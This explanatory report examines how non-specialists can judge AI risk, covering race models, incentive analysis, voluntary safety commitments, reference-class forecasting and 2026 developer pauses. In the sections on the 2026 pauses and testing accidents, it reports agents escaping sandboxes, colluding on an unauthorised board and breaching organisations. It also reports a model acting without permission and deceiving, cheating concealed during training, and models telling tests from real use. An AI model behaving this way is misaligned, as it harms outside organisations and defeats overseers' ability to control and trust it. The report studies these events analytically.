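# Reasoning about AI risk without technical knowledge of machine learning: what works and where it fails

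## What a judgement about AI risk is made of

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Voters, officials, judges and journalists have to take a position on it, and few of them have any training in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems. In this report, a newcomer is a person who reasons well in general but has no working knowledge of machine learning. People disagree about whether a newcomer's view of AI risk is worth hearing.

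### The dispute

One view is that newcomers have almost no basis for judging AI risk. Judging it means predicting what certain machines will do, and someone who does not know how the machines work will think of them in terms of things he does know, such as employees, animals or robots in films. Careful reasoning will not correct this mistake, because it is already in the words he thinks with. Many specialists have held roughly this view. In a survey reported by Grace (2017), most of the 118 machine learning researchers who answered thought that misunderstanding of the research explained a large part of people's worries about AI. Grace was worried herself, but she took the criticism seriously. She wrote that it would be "truly shocking" for her to be right if these researchers disagreed with her about the state of the art.

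She did not defer on every point, though, and the opposite answer starts from those exceptions. Some of the supposed misunderstandings concerned unemployment, or AI ruling over people. These are social consequences that the relevant social scientists have not settled, and training neural networks doesn't teach anyone how governments behave. *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an article by an insider, adds that AI researchers who dismissed outsiders as ignorant were often ignorant themselves of the arguments for extinction risk. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. When CNN asked a former employee of the AI company Anthropic how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to a widely reported hacking incident, an answer that Ball complains anyone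 could have given.

Technical knowledge also doesn't settle the matter, since some of the people who have the most of it disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning (El Destape, *Está delirando*). Hinton warns of a real danger of human extinction, but LeCun has "zero concerns" about it (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

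In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Alex Flint tried to build a case for alarm that a newcomer could check in full. He observes that every powerful system so far, from the courts to Google's search engine, needs people inside it to run. AI may soon allow powerful systems that run without them. People improve whatever they can tinker with, so these systems would get better step by step, and humans would gain power quickly, over years or decades. Existential risk has grown along with human power over the past few millennia, so another fast rise in that power is a reason for concern even if humans never lose control of the machines.

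None of this mentions a neural network, and it is probably the best short argument that newcomers can make some progress unaided. But "soon" is a technical premise, because it is a forecast about machine learning. A reader who expects AI systems to need human minders for another century can accept every other step and feel no urgency. The historical evidence is also a single trend in a single species, and Flint acknowledges that some rapid gains in power have lowered the risk.

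### How developers make a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes the process in stages. A developer begins with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, which is a number, and these numbers are the model's parameters, or "weights". They start out arbitrary, so the output is gibberish. In pre-training, the developer runs an immense quantity of text through the network. A language model typically has to predict the next fragment of text, and after each error an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

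Post-training turns the result into something useful. Developers first train the model further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the model attempts tasks and each attempt is scored by human preference or by an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Between these stages, developers run evaluations, which test what the system can do or tends to do under stated conditions. Finally, they add filters, web access, memory and software that lets the model carry out a task over many steps. A model with such tools is called an agent. After release, developers monitor how it performs and update it.

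People choose the data, the scoring and the tests, and the algorithm finds parameters that do well on them. No one writes the behaviour by hand at any stage, and no one can simply read the parameters to learn what the system will do in a new situation. This leads to the odd situation that Toner (2024) describes in *How to Govern AI*, where non-experts tell her that they don't understand AI, and experts tell her that they don't either and that no one else does.

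### Priors, outside views and inside views

Newcomers to AI risk start with general priors, which are expectations they formed from how people, organisations and evidence behave in other fields, before looking at the details of AI. For example, the prior that companies in a race cut corners suggests that the risk is higher, while the prior that predictions of doom usually fail suggests that it is lower.

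An outside view is an estimate based on how similar cases turned out. The cases chosen as similar are called its reference class. An inside view is an estimate based on a causal account of the particular case. For example, a team writing a school curriculum can estimate its finishing date from its own plan and progress (inside view) or from how long earlier teams took (outside view). *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases.

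People have since come to use "outside view" more loosely. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo lists things he has heard called an outside view, including extending a trend line, deferring to a crowd, and feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. Someone once told him that the outside view is the only way to think about general AI taking off, because nobody has ever seen it happen. He thought this was backwards, since an outside view needs past cases and is worth less the fewer there are. The strict meaning is worth keeping because the method's reputation comes from counting cases. A hunch that AI fears are overblown may be a perfectly good general prior, but that reputation doesn't extend to it.

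A single fact about machine learning can reverse a conclusion drawn from general knowledge. *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI must be an immature field, because experts in a mature field do not disagree this much about how a machine operates. In most fields, that immaturity would be reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near a nuclear bomb, because building one requires a detailed understanding of how it works. A newcomer could reason this far without knowing any machine learning, and feel reassured about AI. But AI developers can build a working model without that kind of understanding, because the training algorithm finds the parameters for them, so the field's immaturity does not offer the same reassurance.

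### Five links

A judgement about AI risk can be divided into five questions, and the overall answer depends on all of them.

1. Capability: how capable do AI systems become, and how soon?
2. Training: does training produce systems that do what their developers intend?
3. Caution: do developers and states act with enough caution?
4. Correction: do institutions notice failures and correct them?
5. Harm: how much harm follows?

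The capability link requires knowledge of machine learning and of the money and hardware behind it. A newcomer can learn from business news whether developers are betting on further progress. Bengio and colleagues put the data centre investments that companies have announced at hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether the techniques behind recent progress will keep producing gains at larger scale is a harder question, which newcomers cannot answer and specialists cannot answer with any confidence. Bengio and colleagues treat a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. Grace understood the researchers in her survey to believe that AI could handle only very well specified problems and that human-level AI was unimaginably far away, and she moved her own estimate towards theirs. The first belief no longer fits systems that take loose instructions in ordinary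 language, so knowing the state of the art in 2017 was not enough to predict where it would go.

Training is the most technical of the five, because judging it requires knowing how reward shapes behaviour in a network and what experiments have shown about this. A newcomer who has set an exam can still predict that a developer who rewards whatever looks like success will get some faking. But ordinary experience can't tell them whether a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks will cheat elsewhere, or whether more training would remove the habit or only hide it. Relying on common sense sometimes leads people to confident wrong answers. One such mistake is to conclude that nobody can get a machine to follow human values because nobody can write them down precisely. Ben Garfinkel replies, in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*,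 that machine learning routinely produces behaviour nobody can specify, such as recognising a face or flying a helicopter. His reply rebuts that argument, but it doesn't prove that training will get human preferences right.

The caution link is familiar to a newcomer because it mostly calls for economics, politics and the study of organisations. A firm with a rival close behind would be tempted to shorten its testing, and knowledge of neural networks would not improve that judgement much. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and add that most such measures remain voluntary. People outside computing have long practice in judging voluntary promises. Whether a given firm tested a given model enough is harder for a newcomer to judge, because it depends on what the tests can detect.

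Judging the correction link takes knowledge of law and public administration, and some idea of what an inspector can see. A newcomer can find out whether any agency has the power to order a model off the market and whether companies must report accidents to it, but not whether the agency's evaluations would reveal a dangerous ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so evaluations could miss dangerous abilities. Outsiders also know particularly little about systems that companies run only internally.

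Judging the harm an AI could do takes knowledge from many fields, and a virologist or a power engineer may have more to offer than a machine learning researcher. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) has two authors who disclaim any special knowledge of AI but have spent years separating real environmental dangers from inflated ones. They discuss a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND. By their account, it ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few warheads exist, yet found it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by secretly making potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. They ask why an AI that could commandeer factories to make gas could not use them to make warheads. It is a good question, and any attentive reader could have asked it. But such a reader cannot work out how much a particular model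 adds to what a would-be poisoner could do without it. Several companies could not rule out that their own 2025 models would give novices meaningful help, and released them with extra safeguards.

### How a mistake in one link spreads

Dan Williams, a philosopher whom Mounk interviewed in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, thinks that AI does not lend itself to hyper-specialised inquiry, because work on any one aspect soon involves the others. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls questions that straddle fields in this way "hybridized". The five links overlap in the same way. The worst problem is that newcomers are weakest on training, and their mistakes there affect their otherwise strong judgements about caution.

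One example is the hacking incident that the former Anthropic employee cited on CNN. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a supposedly sealed computing environment, and got into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the normal safeguards were off and that the engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun also blames leaky sandboxes, and El Destape reports that he thinks the agents did what their designers had built them to do.

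Whether a company's caution is adequate depends on how dangerous the hazard is. Suppose a newcomer hears all this and turns to the caution link. They reason that the company was careless, that carelessness about computer security is common and has familiar remedies, and that a company that has just embarrassed itself has every reason to apply them. Those steps are sensible, but they don't show that the company's caution will soon be adequate, because they leave out the hazard. Similarly, to judge whether a landlord is careful enough in having the boiler checked once a year, you need to know how likely the boiler is to explode, and you can't learn that by studying landlords.

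The two *Breakthrough Journal* authors face the same difficulty. By their account, cheating that went undetected in training earned reward, which reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up, and the agents then used these tactics in new settings. The authors are reassured by the lack of clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend, in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. If their account is right, this is less reassuring than it seems, because developers who unknowingly rewarded cheating in training may also have missed it in the models they released, and the safeguards may be holding back habits learned in training. But if the tactics were limited to impossible tasks in a badly sealed sandbox, the authors are right to be calm. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing how far such habits spread and whether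 later training removes them, which is the kind of knowledge the authors say they lack.

The same mistake can produce alarm. A newcomer who is sure that any sufficiently clever system will turn on its makers will see a misconfigured network as proof of recklessness, and may call for a halt when a competent security team would have been enough. Other pairs of links also depend on each other. For example, whether an agency that needs two years to write a rule is fast enough depends on whether AI capabilities improve gradually or suddenly. This is one reason to be wary of guessing at each link separately and multiplying the results.

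## Predicting developers and governments from their incentives

Newcomers judge caution better than they judge the other four links, and most do it by asking who gains and who loses. The method is good, but people tend to jump straight from "they're in it for the money" to a conclusion. It works better in steps, as in the following example of a company about to release a new model.

1. Name the actor. "The industry" makes no decisions, so pick the company, or better still the people in it who set the release date.
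2. List what the actor gains. Each month of earlier release brings in revenue and takes customers from a rival.
3. Ask who bears the cost of failure. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, most of the cost falls on the hospital and its patients.
4. Ask what people can observe. Customers can see how well the model writes code, but not how carefully anyone tested it. The company can't see how much testing its rivals did either.
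5. Predict. The company will test less than would be best for everyone, and it will skimp most on the precautions that nobody outside can see.

Economists use the term "externality" for harm to people who had no say in the decision that caused it, such as harm from factory smoke. Lawsuits and fines can make the company pay for some of that harm, so a newcomer who knows the liability rules can predict the company's behavior better than one who knows only that companies seek profit.

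The same steps work for a government. A fast-growing AI industry brings it tax revenue and an edge over rival states, and voters seldom reward it for preventing a disaster. Much of what it knows about unreleased models comes from the companies. One would therefore expect it to prefer voluntary promises from them, and to pass binding rules only after some visible harm.

### How a race makes careful teams careless

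*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the competitive part of this reasoning, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

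A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity runs from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters. When it is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains very little by cutting corners.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and each of those wins is now slightly more likely to end in disaster, which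 lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ = 1, maximum enmity and two teams, each team settles at half safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. No team in the model wants a disaster, and because they all cut safety by the same amount, no team's chance of winning changes. The model also leaves out bystanders, whose inclusion would make a disaster worse without changing what any team does, as long as the teams ignore them.

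Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also increase the risk, which most people would not guess. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. With two teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give no risk when the teams know nothing, 33% when each knows only its own capability, and 42% when everyone knows everything. Armstrong and colleagues add that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

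More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formulas give a 3.0% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. At μ = 1, the chance instead rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five. So a newcomer who knows that races are dangerous still can't say whether merging two companies would help. The answer depends on μ, which reflects how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions, and that is a fact about machine learning.

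The model is very simple and leaves out some things that matter. It has one winner and no regulator, and each team chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real developers can reconsider after a scare. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested adding a regulator and pointed out that developers may need some kinds of safety for their products to work at all, a point that turned out to be important in 2026.

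### Flint's inference from the pace of AI

Alex Flint's argument in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* also relies on incentives, but it needs no equations. It makes no claim about whether AI systems will have goals or act as agents, and Flint thinks it would apply equally to computer emulations of human minds. Its first half is the case for alarm from the previous section, that AI will bring a fast rise in human power and with it more existential risk. That half also assumes that once people can build a powerful system, they usually put it to work for their own goals, unless they coordinate not to. The second half asks whether anyone is coordinating:

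1. Developers roll out machine learning about as fast as supply and demand would dictate.
2. Economics predicts that speed if nobody is coordinating, while a coordinated humanity looking for the wisest speed would have no particular reason to choose it. So probably nobody is coordinating.
3. Something can be done about this, because showing that nothing can be done would take a watertight proof.

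Flint infers that civilisation has failed to coordinate on AI from the fact that AI is being rolled out at the rate that supply and demand dictate. To support this, he asks the reader to imagine a world that rolled out nuclear weapons at the market rate. The comparison is persuasive because everyone already knows what nuclear weapons do. Bicycles also reach the shops at the market rate, but nobody takes this as a sign of failed coordination, because that rate is about right for a fairly harmless product. The pace of AI is therefore worrying only if AI is dangerous. Flint has already argued that it is, so his reasoning isn't circular, but that argument depends on the historical link between human power and existential risk, and his observation about pace doesn't strengthen it.

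It is also hard to know how fast AI development would go under market incentives alone, because a company that delays a faulty product to protect its reputation is still following those incentives. In 2021, Flint saw no gap between the actual pace and the one economics would predict. In 2026 there were visible delays. He had allowed for this, writing that a gap might only mean "haphazard regulation on top of haphazard AI development". That is a fair reply, but if the absence of a gap is evidence against coordination, a gap must be at least weak evidence for it.

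The last premise is nearly always true, but it shows only that some action would help a little, not that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

### The record of voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety and security of their AI models. Nobody set up a way to check compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. The incentive method therefore predicts fairly clearly that companies will keep the promises that also help sales and neglect the ones that cost money and that nobody can see.

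In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had met it by the end of 2024. The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

Much of the detail fits the prediction. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only Anthropic described a programme to detect insider threats, and only two companies shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

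But some of the scores don't match what the companies' incentives would suggest. Paying outsiders to report flaws is cheap and makes for good publicity, yet the average score for this was 34.4%, which surprised the researchers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the companies racing hardest, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. If the race alone explained the scores, the members should have done worse. Perhaps famous companies have more reputation to lose, or the promises suited their business better. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody had to commit to either before seeing the scores.

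The scores also measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. Because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the promises, even a high score doesn't show that a promise changed anything.

A promise is a harder test when keeping it would put a developer behind its competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the race model with public information, in which the leader's safety depends on its lead.

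### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

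On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to be working offline, reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

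OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model planned for October. It did so because internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes pressed on with a task without asking the user's permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Anthropic's delay came next, and it is the hardest of these cases to explain by incentives because it did not follow an accident. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), who runs the company, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

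A prediction that no leading developer would stop voluntarily would have been wrong, but the steps at the start of this section help explain why OpenAI stopped when it did. After July, failures hurt OpenAI as well as strangers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a company in that position has commercial reasons to be careful. The shelved model supports the LessWrong commenter's point. Customers will notice if an assistant does things they never authorised and then misreports them, so the safe choice here was nearly the same as the commercial one.

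The stops were also fairly limited. According to its list of releases, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both during the 11 days when it had stopped training its top models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the model's predecessor and just before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), from the Russian-language site InfoCity, reports that Astra was the first public OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" level for the ability to speed up AI development. At Anthropic, smaller research runs continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*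 (2026).

A weaker version of the incentive method's prediction is that developers will pause, but never for long enough to lose their place. This version came after the pauses, so they can't count as evidence for it. It does fit the pauses of two weeks, 11 days and six weeks, which are all short compared with the few months that, according to Amodei, usually separate the leading American companies. It fits Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model badly. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post very critical of Anthropic, cites Amodei's statement that the company held the model back from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. That is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check it.

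### Companies that ask for rules

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress for mandatory audits and for a power to block training, even though most people expect companies to fight regulation.

The race model explains this without assuming good character. In the two-team example with a 50% chance of disaster, each team has an expected payoff of 1/4. If both were forced to choose full safety, each would expect 1/2. Both teams would therefore support a rule requiring full safety, even though neither will adopt it first. The companies can't easily make the rule themselves, because an agreement between competitors to slow down might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown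 would be legal, according to the Chinese version of UA.News' article on the slowdown, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, explains the same behaviour differently. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the big companies want rules whose fixed costs they can absorb and start-ups cannot. Under either explanation, large developers would ask for regulation, so their asking for it doesn't favour either one. But a company trying to escape a race needs rules that bind its closest rivals and should care little whether they cover small firms, while a company trying to shut out start-ups needs rules that cover them. Amodei says the rules should cover only developers at or near the frontier, but he has left it to a regulator to decide where that line falls, so where Anthropic's lobbyists try to put it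 will be better evidence of the company's motive than his essay.

The prediction about governments has been reasonably accurate so far. The developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, the United States had no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The European Union is an exception because its AI Act imposes binding obligations. European governments also want growth, so a newcomer who reasoned only from that motive would have expected them to avoid binding rules too.

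### Direction, size and timing

Incentives are most useful for predicting the direction of the pressure on a developer. Competition pushes developers to test less and pause for less time, and a newcomer can rely on that without knowing any machine learning.

Incentives are a much worse guide to how strong the pressure is. Nobody could have worked out from OpenAI's motives that it would use a fifth as much computing power on monitoring as on the work it monitored, or that Anthropic would choose a delay of six weeks rather than six days. The size of a delay is hard to interpret even afterwards. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a company that loses six weeks in a year still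 gets much further than it would have at its old speed.

Timing is no easier to predict. OpenAI had much the same rivals and investors in June 2026 as in August. The break-in at Hugging Face was what changed in between, and no one could have predicted its timing from OpenAI's motives alone.

Incentives are also a poor guide to whether the technical problem is hard. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, welcomes Anthropic's essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. On Lifland's reading, Amodei thinks the right domestic choices could be enough. They could agree completely about what motivates AI companies and still disagree about this, because they differ on how long it will take to learn to align a superintelligent system. If alignment is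 easy, even a careless company may succeed at it, but if it takes decades to learn, a well-meaning company's six-week delay will make little difference.

### Writing the prediction down first

The main danger of reasoning from incentives is that it is easy to find one that explains whatever a developer does. Had Anthropic not delayed its model, people would have said that competition forced it to go ahead. It did delay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so people can say that the delay was good for business. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's filing for investors had listed the delay as a risk to the company a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The same blog concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. A journalist at Semafor argues that a slowdown suits the developers' finances,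 because each new model costs so much more than the last. Before September, the usual argument was that the same finances made a slowdown impossible. People also find motives this easily for those who warn about AI and those who dismiss it.

Any of these explanations might be true, but a person who can explain both a delay and the lack of one has not predicted either.

The remedy is to write the prediction down before the event, naming the actor, the act, a date and what would prove it wrong. Outsiders also need to be able to see the outcome, so a release date is a better choice than the day Anthropic starts pre-training, which only Anthropic knows. For example, someone who believes that competition sets the pace could predict today that no leading American developer will announce before the end of 2027 that it is holding back its most capable finished model for more than six months, unless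 a law requires it. They should put a probability on it, say 80%, and ask someone who trusts the companies more to do the same. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the event is a bad test and they should pick another.

A newcomer who had done this in June 2026 might well have written that no leading developer would voluntarily stop training its best models for even a week. By the end of August, this would have proved wrong. The newcomer could then have gone back through the steps to find the mistake, which was probably the assumption that outsiders would continue to bear nearly all the harm from failure.

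## Predicting AI from past technologies and organisations

Knowing a developer's incentives does not tell anyone how likely a disaster is. The usual way to get a number is an outside view in the strict sense, a forecast from a reference class. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases that resemble the new one.
2. Count how many of them had the outcome in question.
3. Adjust the result for the ways in which the new case differs.

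A newcomer with a library card can manage the second step. The first is much harder, and a mistake there can ruin the answer.

### One formula, three classes

Suppose *s* of the *n* past cases in a class ended in disaster. Estimating the risk for the next case as *s*/*n* can be unreasonable when *n* is small. If none of five cases ended in disaster, for example, the estimate is exactly zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) instead. It assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster thought every rate of disaster from 0 to 100% equally likely. This is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the list, one that ended in disaster and one that didn't.

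An example question is whether AI will cause an accident that kills at least 1,000 people within fifty years. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy ends up using. All the counts in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Reference class | Cases | Killed 1,000 or more | Estimate | Caused extinction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a new technology would bring disaster | 38 | 1 | 5% | 0 | 2.5% |
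| Hazardous industries | 18 | 11 | 60% | 0 | 5% |
| General-purpose technologies | 8 | 2 | 30% | 0 | 10% |

Someone who sees AI as the latest thing to panic about gets 5%, and someone who sees it as an industry like chemicals gets 60%, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. People also tend to remember the first reference class as "failed predictions of doom". A list of failed predictions contains no disasters by definition, so the forecaster has to collect predictions of doom without looking at how they turned out.

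The estimates for extinction are less reliable. They rank the classes differently, with general-purpose technologies now the most dangerous, only because that list is the shortest. When *s* is zero, the rule gives 1/(*n* + 2), so counting electric light and electric motors as two technologies instead of one lowers the estimated chance of extinction without adding any information about AI. Every class was also certain to show zero extinctions, because nobody would have survived one to record it.

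Adjusting for differences can easily affect the estimate more than the count does. Suppose a forecaster starts from hazardous industries and thinks AI developers are careful enough to halve the odds of disaster. Odds of 60 to 40 become 30 to 40, a probability of about 43%. A forecaster who started from past predictions would have to multiply the odds by about fourteen to reach the same figure. An estimate adjusted that much depends almost entirely on the forecaster's opinions about AI and very little on the reference class.

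Estimates based on real data still depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the danger from superhuman AI and got starting estimates of human extinction by 2070 that ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. One class was the arrival of a much more intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and the large animals there died out. On a weighted average, 6.69% of other species went extinct. Another class was known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, and its average was 0.00539%, more than a thousand times lower. For past inventions that had looked threatening, Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that gives (*s* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1) for *s* catastrophes in *n* cases. The estimates ran from 0.61% to 6.33% across several ways of counting, some by single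 invention and some by category.

Arguments of this kind often turn into what *The Outside View isn't magic* calls reference class tennis, in which each side insists that its own examples belong in the class and the other side's don't. More data won't settle the dispute because, as *Multitudinous outside views* points out, a forecaster needs some idea of what makes cases similar before counting them. Freitas-Groff finds the objection less damning than it sounds, because some classes are more plausible than others, and laying them all out shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. Most of the classes gave less than even odds of doom, but few made the risk small enough to ignore. This result is useful against anyone who claims to be certain, but it doesn't much help an official who has to decide between a risk of 0.1% and one of 10%.

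### How organisations have accidents

A past case can also show how something goes wrong, which may be worth knowing even when nobody knows how often it does. Two sociologists have shaped much of the thinking about this.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that helped carry heat away from the reactor stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had apparently left the valves on their pipes closed. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Thinking the system was too full of water, they cut back the emergency cooling.

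Perrow argued that such accidents come from two features of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each failure sets off the next before anyone has time to think. He expected systems with both features to have serious accidents sooner or later, however good the staff. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Critics reply that air traffic control and aircraft carriers have both features and go for years with few serious accidents. It is also easy to rate a system as complex once it has failed.

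Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the designers assumed that hot gas would not damage them. After an early flight, engineers found that it had. They studied the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. When they found more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so the standard slipped a little each time. The evening before the last launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer argued that the weather was too cold for the seals, but they couldn't prove it to NASA's usual standard and were overruled.

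Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The records showed people following the rules and believing the shuttle was safe to fly, although she had expected to find managers who broke rules and knowingly gambled to keep to a schedule. A newcomer who reasons only from incentives would miss the normalisation of deviance, because it can happen without anyone wanting to cut corners.

### The testing accidents of 2026

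In several cases in 2026, AI models being tested got into the computers of real organisations. One was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the first in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

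Perrow's theory fits only part of this. He reserved the term "system accident" for several failures that combine in a way nobody expected, and called it a "component failure" when one part fails with consequences any engineer would predict. A test environment with an accidental route to the internet looks like a component failure, and the remedy is to check the environment properly. The traffic between the agents is closer to a system accident. Nobody had planned for hundreds of them to work together, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

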